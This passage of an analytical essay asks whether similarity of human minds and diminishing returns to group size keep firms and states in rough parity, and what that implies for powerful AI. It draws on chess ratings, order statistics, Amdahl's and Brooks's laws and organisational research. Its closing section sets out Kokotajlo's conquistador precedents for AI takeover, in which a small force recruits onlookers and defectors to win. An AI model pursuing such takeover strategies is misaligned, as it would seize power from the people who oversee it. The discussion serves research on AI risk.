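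Her reply weakens the inference from similar brains to sudden progress in AI, but it does less damage to premise 1 and in one way supports it. If clever people are those in whom the shared design works properly, there is a limit to how clever people can be, and no company can hire anyone far beyond it. An AI with a different design might have a different limit.

Grace attacked premise 1 directly in her later essay on the case for AI risk, using chess. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, which would mean a ratio of 100,000 to one. She puts the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses on a chess website. The human range is therefore between 0.7 and five times as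 wide as the distance from random play to amateur play, so even the lowest estimate makes it a substantial part of the scale from random play to the best players.

But Elo ratings cover only one game, in which practice counts for a lot. They also reflect how much the game rewards skill, since players competing at tossing coins would all have the same rating whatever their abilities. And the gap doesn't measure headroom, which is how much better than the best humans it is possible to be.

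*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay labelled "free speculation", questions how far apart humans and animals are on Yudkowsky's scale. People can go to space and chimpanzees can't, but people have language, which lets them exchange complex ideas and build up knowledge over generations. The essay suggests that humans might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, and that language explains the rest of the gap. It suggests that we might therefore get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", because a species can acquire language only once and AI might not get a second jump of the same size.

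The evidence for this is thin. The essay mentions children who grew up without human contact and seemed no better than animals at solving problems, but neglect and abuse could explain that as well as the lack of language. One reader replied that if sharing knowledge made humans powerful, machines should gain even more from it, because they can share knowledge far better. The essay's author accepted that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth, though perhaps for reasons other than overwhelming intelligence.

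### How long did machines take to cross the human range?

If the range of human ability is very narrow, a machine should progress quickly from poor human performance to the best. In chess, this took about four decades. Grace dates amateur-level computer chess to the 1950s, roughly when research began, and world-champion level to 1997.

AI progressed faster in mathematics. In 2021 language models still got many word problems for schoolchildren wrong. In July 2024 systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal, and a year later a newer system scored 35, enough for gold. The contestants are among the best school mathematicians in the world, so AI crossed most of the range of ability among schoolchildren in about four years.

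Neither case measures how wide the range of human ability is, because the time machines take to cross it also depends on how fast they are improving. Chess programs improved over decades in which computers were slow and few people worked on the problem, while language models improved as companies spent billions of dollars on them. The two cases do suggest that AI will not necessarily go from village idiot to Einstein overnight, but that the crossing can still be short compared with the time governments and companies take to adapt.

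### What does ability buy?

Premises 3 and 4 assume that thinking matters to power. If it does, clever people should have more power than others, and to some extent they do.

*More than general intelligence cognitive abilities and class structure* uses the results of ten aptitude tests that Americans took between the ages of 14 and 22. General intelligence predicted their later education, income and occupational status, but so did specific abilities, such as technical skill, speed, and skill with mathematics and words. The specific abilities predicted differences even between siblings, so family background cannot be the whole explanation.

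General ability also seems to set a minimum for some careers, without guaranteeing a top job to those who meet it. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, an archived page of career advice, cites US government data in which the correlation between mental ability and occupational level is 0.72, where 0 would mean that ability was no guide to level and 1 that it predicted level exactly. In the data, people in low-level jobs have a wide range of scores, but few people with low scores reach the higher levels.

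*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a blog post by someone who joined a study of such children at age 11, quotes David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell's findings on them four decades later. They had published 85 books and 7,572 academic articles and obtained 681 patents. About 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Both percentages are far higher than a random group's, but nearly 98% of these gifted children did not become top executives of big companies.

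Grace notes that the rewards of intelligence are modest. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which doesn't give them control over anyone. Elected officials are slightly cleverer than the public on average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Many people who become rich and famous through cleverness, such as writers and comedians, succeed by displaying it. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become rich.

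Sweden offers a better test, because its army measured the abilities of nearly every young man for decades. Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) used these records to study politicians, and Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used them to study chief executives. Both groups scored above average, and the heads of large companies scored higher than the heads of small ones. But even the heads of large companies were not typically extraordinary, and many men who scored higher never ran a company.

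These facts could mean that ability matters a great deal to power but people differ too little in ability for it to show, or that ability doesn't matter much. Grace leans towards the second explanation because the gaps in chess ability are large. She also thinks most human power comes from society. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob lives much as a present-day genius does, and his advantage over Alice comes from what other people have discovered and built, and from the banks and communication systems that let people co-operate.

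This comparison shows only that intelligence achieves little without a society around it. To argue that it also achieves little within one, Grace relies on the observation that modern geniuses live ordinary lives. Many of them may never have wanted power, and some who did may have preferred research to administration.

### Does power come from authority instead?

The podcaster Patel (2026) makes a similar case about AI in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone pointed out that this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. By the same definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Such a definition guarantees that intelligence brings power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't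 have the most of it, since "the physicists are not running the world."

Patel thinks people get the wrong idea about power from games such as Go and Diplomacy, which are designed to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Outside games, power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get other people to co-operate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Hobbes held much the same view of where the greatest power comes from.

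But people compete for authority, and winning an election or rising through a party takes persuasion, timing and a sense of what others want. These are mental abilities, even if no IQ test measures them. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He claims only that training AI systems to be very good at tasks such as coding will not automatically make them good at gaining power. That is plausible, but whether they become good at it also depends on what developers train them to do next. An AI that companies train to sell, negotiate and manage would learn skills much closer to Trump's.

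One of his readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The answer is probably no, which suggests that the presidency also requires some minimum intelligence. Another asked whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points. Nobody knows, but the question is useful because it holds everything else about him fixed. Patel's comparison of physicists with presidents doesn't, because the two groups also differ in ambition, charm and choice of career.

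Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that differences in IQ are only modestly linked to income among individuals but strongly linked to success among countries. Clever societies co-operate better and save more, and everyone in them benefits from the inventions of a few. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, not a single AI to outwit the world.

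The comparison between countries is weak evidence because rich countries have better schools and healthier children, so wealth could cause high test scores as easily as high scores could cause wealth. If Patel is right anyway, a lone scheming AI is less likely to succeed, but firms that outcompete everyone else would also end parity, legally and with their customers' help. His argument also fits premise 4 better than it first appears. If thinking mostly benefits groups, then human groups with similar members would be roughly matched, and a group whose members think much better could pull ahead.

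### Why a weak correlation proves so little

People who think intelligence matters a great deal have a standard reply to the evidence about income and office, based on what statisticians call range restriction. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but in a professional league, where almost everyone is very tall, it may be a poor guide to who scores the most points. Players' heights vary too little for the effect of height to stand out from everything else that matters. Human beings might likewise vary too little in intelligence for its effect to stand out.

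The effect has a formula. Let r be the correlation between ability and power across all minds, and let u be the spread of ability among humans divided by the spread among all minds. The correlation among humans alone is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose that power depends linearly on ability, plus other things such as luck, money and allies, and that both ability and power have a standard deviation of 1 across all minds. Ability then accounts for r² of the variance in power (the square of the standard deviation), and the other things account for 1 − r². Among humans, the standard deviation of ability is only u, so ability contributes r²u² to the variance, while the other things still contribute 1 − r². The correlation among humans is the standard deviation due to ability, ru, divided by the total standard deviation, √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

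Suppose that the correlation between intelligence and power across all minds (r) is 0.9, and that the spread of intelligence among humans is a tenth of the full spread (u = 0.1). The correlation among humans alone is then ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.09/√0.1981, or about 0.2. Someone who studied only humans would find this weak correlation and might wrongly conclude that intelligence has little to do with power.

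The same formula, run backwards, gives the correlation across all minds that would lie behind a given result among humans:

| Human spread as a share of the spread among all minds | If the correlation among humans is 0.1 | If it is 0.2 | If it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A half | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| A fifth | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| A tenth | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

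A correlation of 0.2 among humans is therefore compatible with almost any correlation above 0.2 across all minds. The correct value depends on u, which Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about. Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot and Einstein implies a row at the bottom of the table or below it, while Grace's chess ratings suggest one nearer the top. So range restriction can be used to defend the claim that intelligence brings power only if we first assume that the human range is narrow.

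There is also no agreed way to measure u. It requires a scale of ability that works for mice, people and future machines, and even among people IQ provides only a ranking. The value of u also depends on which minds are compared, since adding a few imaginary superintelligences could make the human share of the spread arbitrarily small.

Psychologists who study hiring face a much easier version of this problem. Employers can see how well people perform only if they hire them, and the people they hire tend to have higher scores than those they reject. Researchers can correct for this because they know roughly how applicants' scores vary. Yet they long put the correlation between mental ability and job performance at 0.51 and more recently at 0.31, mainly because some of them concluded that the earlier corrections were too large. If experts disagree that much about applicants for ordinary jobs,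 a correction for all possible minds can't be much more than a guess.

Range restriction also shrinks a correlation without changing the average gain from each extra unit of ability. In the worked example, the correlation among humans is 0.2, so a person one standard deviation above average in ability is on average 0.2 standard deviations above average in power. If the same straight-line relationship held, a mind ten human standard deviations above average in ability would be about two standard deviations above average in power, in the top 2% or 3% of people. It would have a good deal of influence but nothing like control of the world. Grace's income figures give a similar result. If 30 IQ points add $6,000 to $18,500 a year, ten standard deviations would add $30,000 to $92,500 a year.

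The formula allows ability to matter a great deal across all minds, with a correlation of 0.9, while still giving a very clever machine only a moderate advantage over people. For such a machine to dominate everyone, each increase in ability would have to bring a larger advantage somewhere beyond the human range. That could happen, because a slightly better player can win a contest nearly every time, and the winner can use the prize in the next one. Each increase could also bring a smaller advantage, if many tasks leave little room for improvement or if something other than thinking becomes the limit. Data about humans can't show which would happen, because they don't cover abilities beyond the human range.

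Evidence from other species avoids the problem, because species differ far more in intelligence than people do, but that evidence is mixed. Grace's example of the elephants and the gnats is hard to reconcile with a strong link between intelligence and power. Humans' power to decide whether elephants survive supports such a link, but humans also have language, hands and thousands of years of shared knowledge. Nobody can say how much of that power they would have kept with the same brains and none of those things.

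## Why does adding more people bring less and less?

Even if nobody is much cleverer than anyone else, an organisation might still outthink its rivals by employing more people. According to premise 2 of the argument from similar minds, this doesn't work well because each further person adds less than the one before. A few causes of these diminishing returns put a ceiling on what a group can do. Others only slow its gains, so a large enough organisation can still end up far ahead.

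### Picking the best idea

Some work, such as coming up with a strategy, consists of having one good idea. People can't split that work, but each can suggest an idea and the group can keep the best one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model of this. He assumed that the quality of each person's ideas follows the same normal curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

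The expected score of the best of n ideas has an exact formula. Let φ(x) be the height of the normal curve at x standard deviations above average, and Φ(x) the share of ideas that fall below x. One particular person has the best idea, at level x, if that person's idea lands at x and the other n − 1 all land below it, which gives φ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n people could be that person, so the expected best is

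100 + 20n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

with the integral running over all values of x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version, which also covers the second-best idea, the third-best and so on.

For two people the formula gives about 111, for 100 people 150, and for 1,000 people 165. Miles simulated the model and read lower values off his charts, roughly 107, 125 and 135, so he underestimated large groups. But his conclusion still holds, because going from one person to 100 adds 50 points and the next 900 people add only 15. Doubling the advantage that 100 people have over one would take about two million people. For seven billion people, which Miles left as an exercise, the formula gives about 228.

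Real organisations gain even less from adding people, because colleagues tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Suppose half the variation in the quality of ideas is common to the whole group, perhaps because everyone went to the same schools and read the same reports. The best of 1,000 ideas then scores about 146, which fewer than 60 people with independent ideas could match.

The assumption of a normal curve matters a great deal here. O'Boyle and Aguinis found that a lopsided Pareto curve fitted output better in most of their samples, and ideas might follow one too. On a Pareto curve where ideas twice as good are eight times as rare, the best of 100 ideas would be about four times as good as the average idea, and the best of 1,000 about nine times as good. Each further tenfold increase in people would roughly double the quality of the best idea. Returns would still diminish,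 since ten times the people would not bring ten times the quality, but the gain from size would not fade away as it does on the normal curve. Nobody has measured which curve strategic ideas follow.

### Recognising it

Miles's model also assumes that the group always knows which idea is best. He points out that a real company adopts an idea only if the people in charge can see that it is good. His example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. The move more or less won the game. A company that played Go by collecting suggestions from its staff would almost certainly have rejected it, even if somebody had proposed it.

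The model can include imperfect judgement. Suppose a chief executive adopts the idea they rate highest, and their ratings have a correlation of r with the ideas' real quality. The gain over 100 is then r times what the formula gives. If r is 0.5, a company of 1,000 people gets an idea worth 132 instead of 165, which is about what a perfect judge would get from 12 people. The table shows the expected quality of the idea that a group adopts.

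| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Half the variation shared, perfect judge | Independent ideas, judge with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 149 |

A million people with the mediocre judge do slightly worse than 100 with the perfect one. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 would help a company of 1,000 people as much as hiring 9,000 more. This supports Arbital's view that corporate strategy is more like Go than airliner design. If strategy depends mainly on the judgement of a few people at the top, rivals can keep up by finding a few people who are about as good.

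An organisation is less limited by its ability to recognise good ideas when it can test them. Miles admits that he couldn't design a rocket, but he can tell that a design needs work if the rocket explodes. A drug company can adopt a treatment that nobody on its board understands, because a trial shows whether patients recover. But tests cost money, and some plans allow only one attempt. For example, a government can't fight the same war ten times to find out which strategy works.

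### A crowd against Kasparov

Chess offers some evidence on how much extra people help with strategy, and it is more mixed than Arbital's brief mention of Kasparov's victory over the World suggests. Microsoft (1999) hosted the game, which lasted from June to October 1999. Anyone could vote on the World's next move, and the World played the most popular one. More than 58,000 people voted, advised by four chess prodigies aged 14 to 19. The World resigned after 62 moves, when 51% of voters chose to give up.

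In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen takes the game as proof that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any member's reach. The voters were not an elite group. On one move, 2.4% of the votes went to illegal moves, and on others up to 10% went to moves that experts thought obviously bad. Another crowd had already lost badly to Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. Yet Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that he had put more energy into this game than any other.

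Nielsen's explanation is that the World had found a way to organise itself. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser and US women's champion, read the public forum, wrote to stronger players, and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, so people could examine different branches without repeating one another's work. Between moves 10 and 50, the World always played the move she recommended. So strategic work can partly be done in parallel if someone keeps track of what everyone has worked out.

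It is less clear that the other 58,000 people contributed much. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought the only things that mattered were a few experts and everyone else's willingness to follow them. He estimated that Kasparov was only 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, and thought three ordinary grandmasters analysing together at a move a day would be favourites against Kasparov. Someone who had voted in the game recalled that by move 18 the other advisers no longer mattered. Nielsen replied that Krush had described getting useful ideas from many people.

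According to The Independent's *Games*, Kasparov also had help from two people and several computers, and his team spent more than 100 hours on the game. He could also read the World's deliberations on the forum. At move 51 the vote went against Krush's recommendation for the first time in three months, and she came to suspect ballot stuffing. Kasparov said the game swung decisively his way after that move. The World may therefore have lost as much because of a flawed voting system as because of weaker chess.

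A larger crowd did better in 2025. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the World, advised by five coaches, drew with the top-ranked player in 32 moves. The pieces started in shuffled positions, so memorised openings were little help. At move five, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and the World avoided it by only 700 votes. It is hard to say how much of the draw came from human thinking, because chess programs are far stronger than they were in 1999 (*Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World*). Tens of thousands of people did not beat the best individual in either game, but they came closer than the simplest form of premise 2 would suggest.

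### Work that has to wait

A team can add up a thousand numbers quickly by giving each member a share of the list. It can't simulate a thousand seconds of weather in the same way, because whoever works on second 100 needs the result for second 99. Most jobs include some serial work like this, where each step depends on the one before.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely serial work limits the gain from extra processors. If a share s of a job is serial and n workers split the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

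1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, and ten of those days are serial work, which can't be split between people. Ten people finish it in 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. A hundred people need 10.9 days, a speed-up of 9.2. However many people work on it, it takes at least ten days, so a job that is 10% serial can go at most ten times as fast.

This ceiling applies only to a job of fixed size. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, observed in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If 100 people work for the full 100 days, and ten of those days still go to serial work, they get through about 90 times as much as one person would. A large organisation can therefore do far more than a small one without finishing any one job much sooner.

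Miles illustrates the difference with two ways of sending a large file. A dial-up connection starts delivering at once but carries little, while a disk in the post carries a huge amount but takes days to arrive. Companies are like the disk because they get through a lot of thinking but react slowly. Arbital likewise says that speed does not parallelise. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why people can control companies, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. It also supports premise 4, because a rival with far fewer people may still have time to see what a large organisation is doing and respond.

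Some work has almost no part that must be done in sequence. In the online discussion *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, one commenter argued that every network of computers suffers diminishing returns, because the overhead of managing it grows faster than the network. Another replied that many jobs break into independent chunks and that a good design keeps the overhead small. The system that looks up internet addresses works this way, and the second commenter thought such a system would run out of room on Earth before it became too slow. But looking things up is unusually easy to divide. When people in a company split work, they generally have to explain their parts to one another.

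### Talking to everyone

If everyone in a group of n people needs to talk to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 1,000 make 499,500. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a huge IBM operating system in the 1960s, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why large software projects run late. The book also states what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New staff need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work.

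Conversations between pairs can cancel the benefit of adding people at a surprisingly small team size. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and every pair has to spend half an hour of that talking. In a team of ten, each person talks for 4.5 hours, which leaves the team 355 hours for work. A team of 40 has 820 hours left, the most any team can have. A team of 60 has only 630, and a team of 81 has none.

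Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. A pyramid in which each manager has ten subordinates can connect any number of people with fewer channels than it has members. But messages between the top and the bottom must pass through several people and may change on the way.

### Giving orders through a pyramid

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that these changes limit how large a firm can grow. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If the fraction is the same at every step and losses compound, a firm with n levels keeps that fraction raised to the power n − 1. Suppose a tenth of the intention disappears at each handover. After five handovers, 0.9⁵ or 59% is left. (Five handovers need six levels, which at ten subordinates per manager is enough for 100,000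 workers.)

Williamson took his evidence from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on stories and drawings in a chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, recount how an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing. Bartlett also found that people often felt sure they had passed on everything important. In a firm, messages get distorted on the way up as well as on the way down, and the people at the top need accurate reports as well as obedience. As the firm grows, the chief executive also knows less about each part of it.

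The losses do less damage than one might expect from the 59% figure. With ten subordinates to a manager, each new level multiplies the workforce by ten and the useful output by nine, so each unit of output costs about 11% more. That could stop a firm with thin profits from growing, but a state at war might accept that increase to have an army ten times the size. Williamson's model is therefore a better explanation of why businesses stop growing than of why no empire has conquered the world.

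Losses also probably don't compound so regularly, because managers can write orders down, ask questions, and check the result. Questionnaires from 2,363 people in 215 departments showed that control over people's behaviour hardly carried from one level to the next, while control over their output passed through three levels with relatively little loss. A head office that sets a sales target doesn't need to know how each shop meets it. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* uses a mathematical model of social influence to argue that ties between people at the same level can limit losses too.

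van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go much further than Williamson and claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a manager with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers, and asks worse questions the next time. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight runs out of ten. But no collapse appeared in an earlier version, where the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions. It appeared after they made the answers deteriorate faster than that, by raising the relationship to the power 1.2. Bartlett's work gives some reason to expect distortion to feed on itself, but the prediction of inevitable failure depends on a number they chose.

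### Small groups in the laboratory

In 1913, Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, published results on how much force men exerted alone and in groups. In a group of two, each man exerted 93% of the force a man exerted alone, and in a group of eight, each exerted 49%. Adding an eighth man to a group of seven left the total force unchanged, at about 3.9 times that of one man.

Ringelmann's groups might have done badly because they pulled at different moments or because each man tried less hard. Latané, Williams and Harkins separated the two causes in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979). They asked blindfolded students in headphones to shout as loudly as they could. In real groups of six, each student produced about 36% of the sound they made alone. When students only believed that five others were shouting with them, each still produced only about 74%. So people tried less hard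 when they thought others were shouting too, and the rest of the loss came from the difficulty of acting together.

The American psychologist Ivan Steiner gave a general formula for losses like these in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). A group's actual productivity is its potential productivity minus the losses from faulty process. The potential depends on the task. When a group pulls a rope, everyone's effort adds up, while a puzzle needs only one member to find the answer, as in Miles's model. Other tasks fail if any member fails, so each extra person makes failure more likely. If 100 people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is only 37%. That helps explain how rivals can find out what a large organisation is planning.

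Steiner's formula doesn't cover whether some groups are generally better than others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested this in 2010 by giving 192 small groups a range of tasks. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance. It also predicted performance on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, collective intelligence correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members. Groups did better when their members could read one another's emotions and took equal turns to speak.

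If this is right, it is a problem for the argument from similar minds. Two organisations with equally clever staff could differ greatly in how well they think, and one could pull ahead by organising its conversations better. But the finding is disputed. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, argued that there was too little evidence that the factor existed, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, defended it. According to *High-performing teams*, Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. That would make a group about as clever as the people in it, which fits premise 3.

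Combining the studies has not settled the matter. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled results for 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between collective intelligence and performance on separate tasks, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.40. Collective intelligence seemed to predict performance better than members' IQs did in some settings, but the paper calls the studies sparse and too small, and advises employers not to act on them yet. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed 1,356 groups and found strong support for a three-part structure of memory, attention and reasoning, though Woolley has taken part in much of the research that supports the idea of collective intelligence. These experiments test a handful of people at a time, so they can't show what happens when a ministry grows from 1,000 people to 10,000.

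### More researchers

Economists model research output as proportional to Nᵏ, where N is the number of researchers. If k is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the output. Charles Jones, who used this form in his 1995 work on economic growth, attributed the shortfall to duplication, as when two laboratories make the same discovery. Newly hired researchers may also be less able than those already there.

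Estimates of k vary widely. Samuel Kortum's paper on American patents (1993) gave a range of 0.1 to 0.6, and later models of competition between firms often assume 0.5. A hundred times as much research would produce roughly 1.6 times the output if k is 0.1, ten times if it is 0.5, and 16 times if it is 0.6. The estimates mostly compare what firms spend on research with the patents they obtain. Patents are a poor measure of discovery, because a firm might patent every small improvement and keep its most valuable discovery secret.

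Unlike Amdahl's law, a power law with an exponent below 1 sets no ceiling on output. With an exponent of 0.5, a country with 100 times as many researchers as its neighbour would still discover ten times as much every year. Premise 2 could therefore be true of research while the larger country pulled steadily ahead. Rough parity in research depends heavily on whether the neighbour can copy the larger country's discoveries.

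Ideas also get harder to find over time, which is a separate effect from the diminishing returns to adding more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. This may help parity in a different way, because followers can learn from the leader's solutions to the hard problems.

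### Where large teams win

Despite these limits, Boeing designs airliners that no single engineer could. NASA's Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people at its peak, most of them at contractors, put men on the Moon. Teams like these achieve far more than any one person could because the work divides into parts that need different knowledge, and nobody has time to master it all. One engineer understands engines and another understands wings.

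Dividing the work also eases the other limits. Suppose 1,000 engineers work in 100 teams of ten, with everyone talking to their own team and the 100 team leaders talking to one another. That takes 9,450 communication channels, about 2% of the 499,500 needed if everyone talked to everyone. This works only if the teams agree early on how the parts will fit together. Tests also help, because a wind tunnel can show that a wing is good without the chief executive having to judge it.

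Miles argues that specialisation makes an organisation's intelligence broader but not higher, since human minds still do each part of the work. That seems right about the parts, but an airliner is better than anything one very good engineer could build, so breadth can improve the quality of the finished product.

Boeing has not pulled away from its competitors, but diminishing returns may not be the main reason. Its rival Airbus can also hire thousands of engineers and divide the work in much the same way. Only a few companies make large airliners, as one would expect in an industry where small teams can't compete. If developing weapons is more like building airliners than playing Go, the states that can afford the largest teams will have an advantage, and the others will need allies, spies or a cheaper weapon to keep up.

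### Why isn't there one big firm?

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997) sets out his answer. Buying something in a market has costs, such as finding out the price and negotiating a contract. Producing it inside the firm has other costs, because managers make plans that go wrong and put people and money in the wrong places, and staff try less hard than they would in a small business. A firm grows until organising one more transaction itself would cost more than leaving it to the market.

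For this to limit firms, internal costs have to rise with size. Williamson argued that they can, because a giant firm can't reproduce the incentives of independence. If it could, it should be able to buy up small firms, leave them alone when they do well, step in only when it can help, and so do at least as well as they did separately. He thought that, besides the distortion of messages, senior managers in large firms become insulated from everyone else, workers lose sight of what their work is for, and pay comes to depend more on rank than on results.

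American data give some support to the idea that firm size has a limit. Adelman (1978) found that the 117 largest industrial firms held 45% of industrial assets in both 1931 and 1960, and Canbäck calculated the same share for 1994. If size brought a great advantage, the largest firms' share should have kept growing. Canbäck also concluded that firms are limited by the number of employees they can manage, because that number had stayed remarkably stable while their assets and output grew. This is close to what premise 2 predicts, but he acknowledged that nobody had coherently measured the disadvantages of size.

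However, *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the share of assets held by the top 1% of American corporations had grown persistently over the past century. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because they cover different sets of firms, but they make it hard to say that size stopped being an advantage. Competition law also prevents some mergers companies want, so stable shares can't prove that bureaucracy limits firms' growth.

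Coase thought the limit on a firm's size could change. He expected firms to grow with inventions such as the telephone, which make it cheaper to manage people far away. But he noted that many inventions also make it cheaper to use the market, so firms grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more. The same comparison would apply to a firm staffed by AI agents that passed on instructions without garbling them.

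## Is similarity of minds what really keeps firms and states in check?

The limits on adding people help explain why human organisations think about equally well. According to Premise 4, this is why they can check one another. But if similar minds were enough to keep groups in check, no group of people could have overwhelmed another for long, and many have, including some tiny ones.

### Five hundred men in Mexico

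In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that a small force can conquer large parts of the world with only modest advantages.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a while. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses, and smallpox then spread through the country. He returned in 1521 and took the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his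 army.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. The Inca empire was much larger than the Aztecs', but a plague was sweeping through it and Atahualpa had just beaten his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised to come in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue, took Atahualpa hostage and gave orders through him for months. Pizarro later killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. A puppet emperor, Manco Inca, eventually rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not finish the conquest until 1572.

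In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. By 1513 he held many of the ports, though neither plague nor civil war had helped him.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of this. But he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and the training to use it would have conquered Mexico. He suggests the invaders also had more experience of conquest. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, while nobody had warned Atahualpa about what happened to the Aztec emperor.

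In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo criticised the idea that anyone who wants to take over the world must be stronger than everyone else combined. He says conquest is mostly a matter of persuading people to obey. An invader wins a small battle, some of the onlookers or losers join him, and the next battle is easier. This counts against the view that coalitions protect the weak. Eleven ordinary people can beat someone ten times as strong as each of them, but not if he recruits a few of them first.

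Historians object to parts of the story. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) rejects the idea that a handful of exceptional men defeated an empire. The native allies did most of the fighting, for their own reasons, and Spanish control remained patchy long after the official victory. On this view, Tenochtitlan fell to what looks like an ordinary coalition against a leading power, and the native allies suffered when the Spanish later broke their treaties with them.

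Disease may also have mattered more than Kokotajlo allows. He points out that smallpox reached Mexico well after Cortés did, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. But it also killed the emperor who had taken charge of the Aztec resistance. In Peru an epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the civil war. Disease may therefore have created the divisions that the invaders exploited, even if it didn't decide the battles.

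Camilla Townsend puts more weight on technology in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). She argues that Europeans were ahead because people in the Old World had farmed for thousands of years longer, which gave them more time to accumulate inventions.

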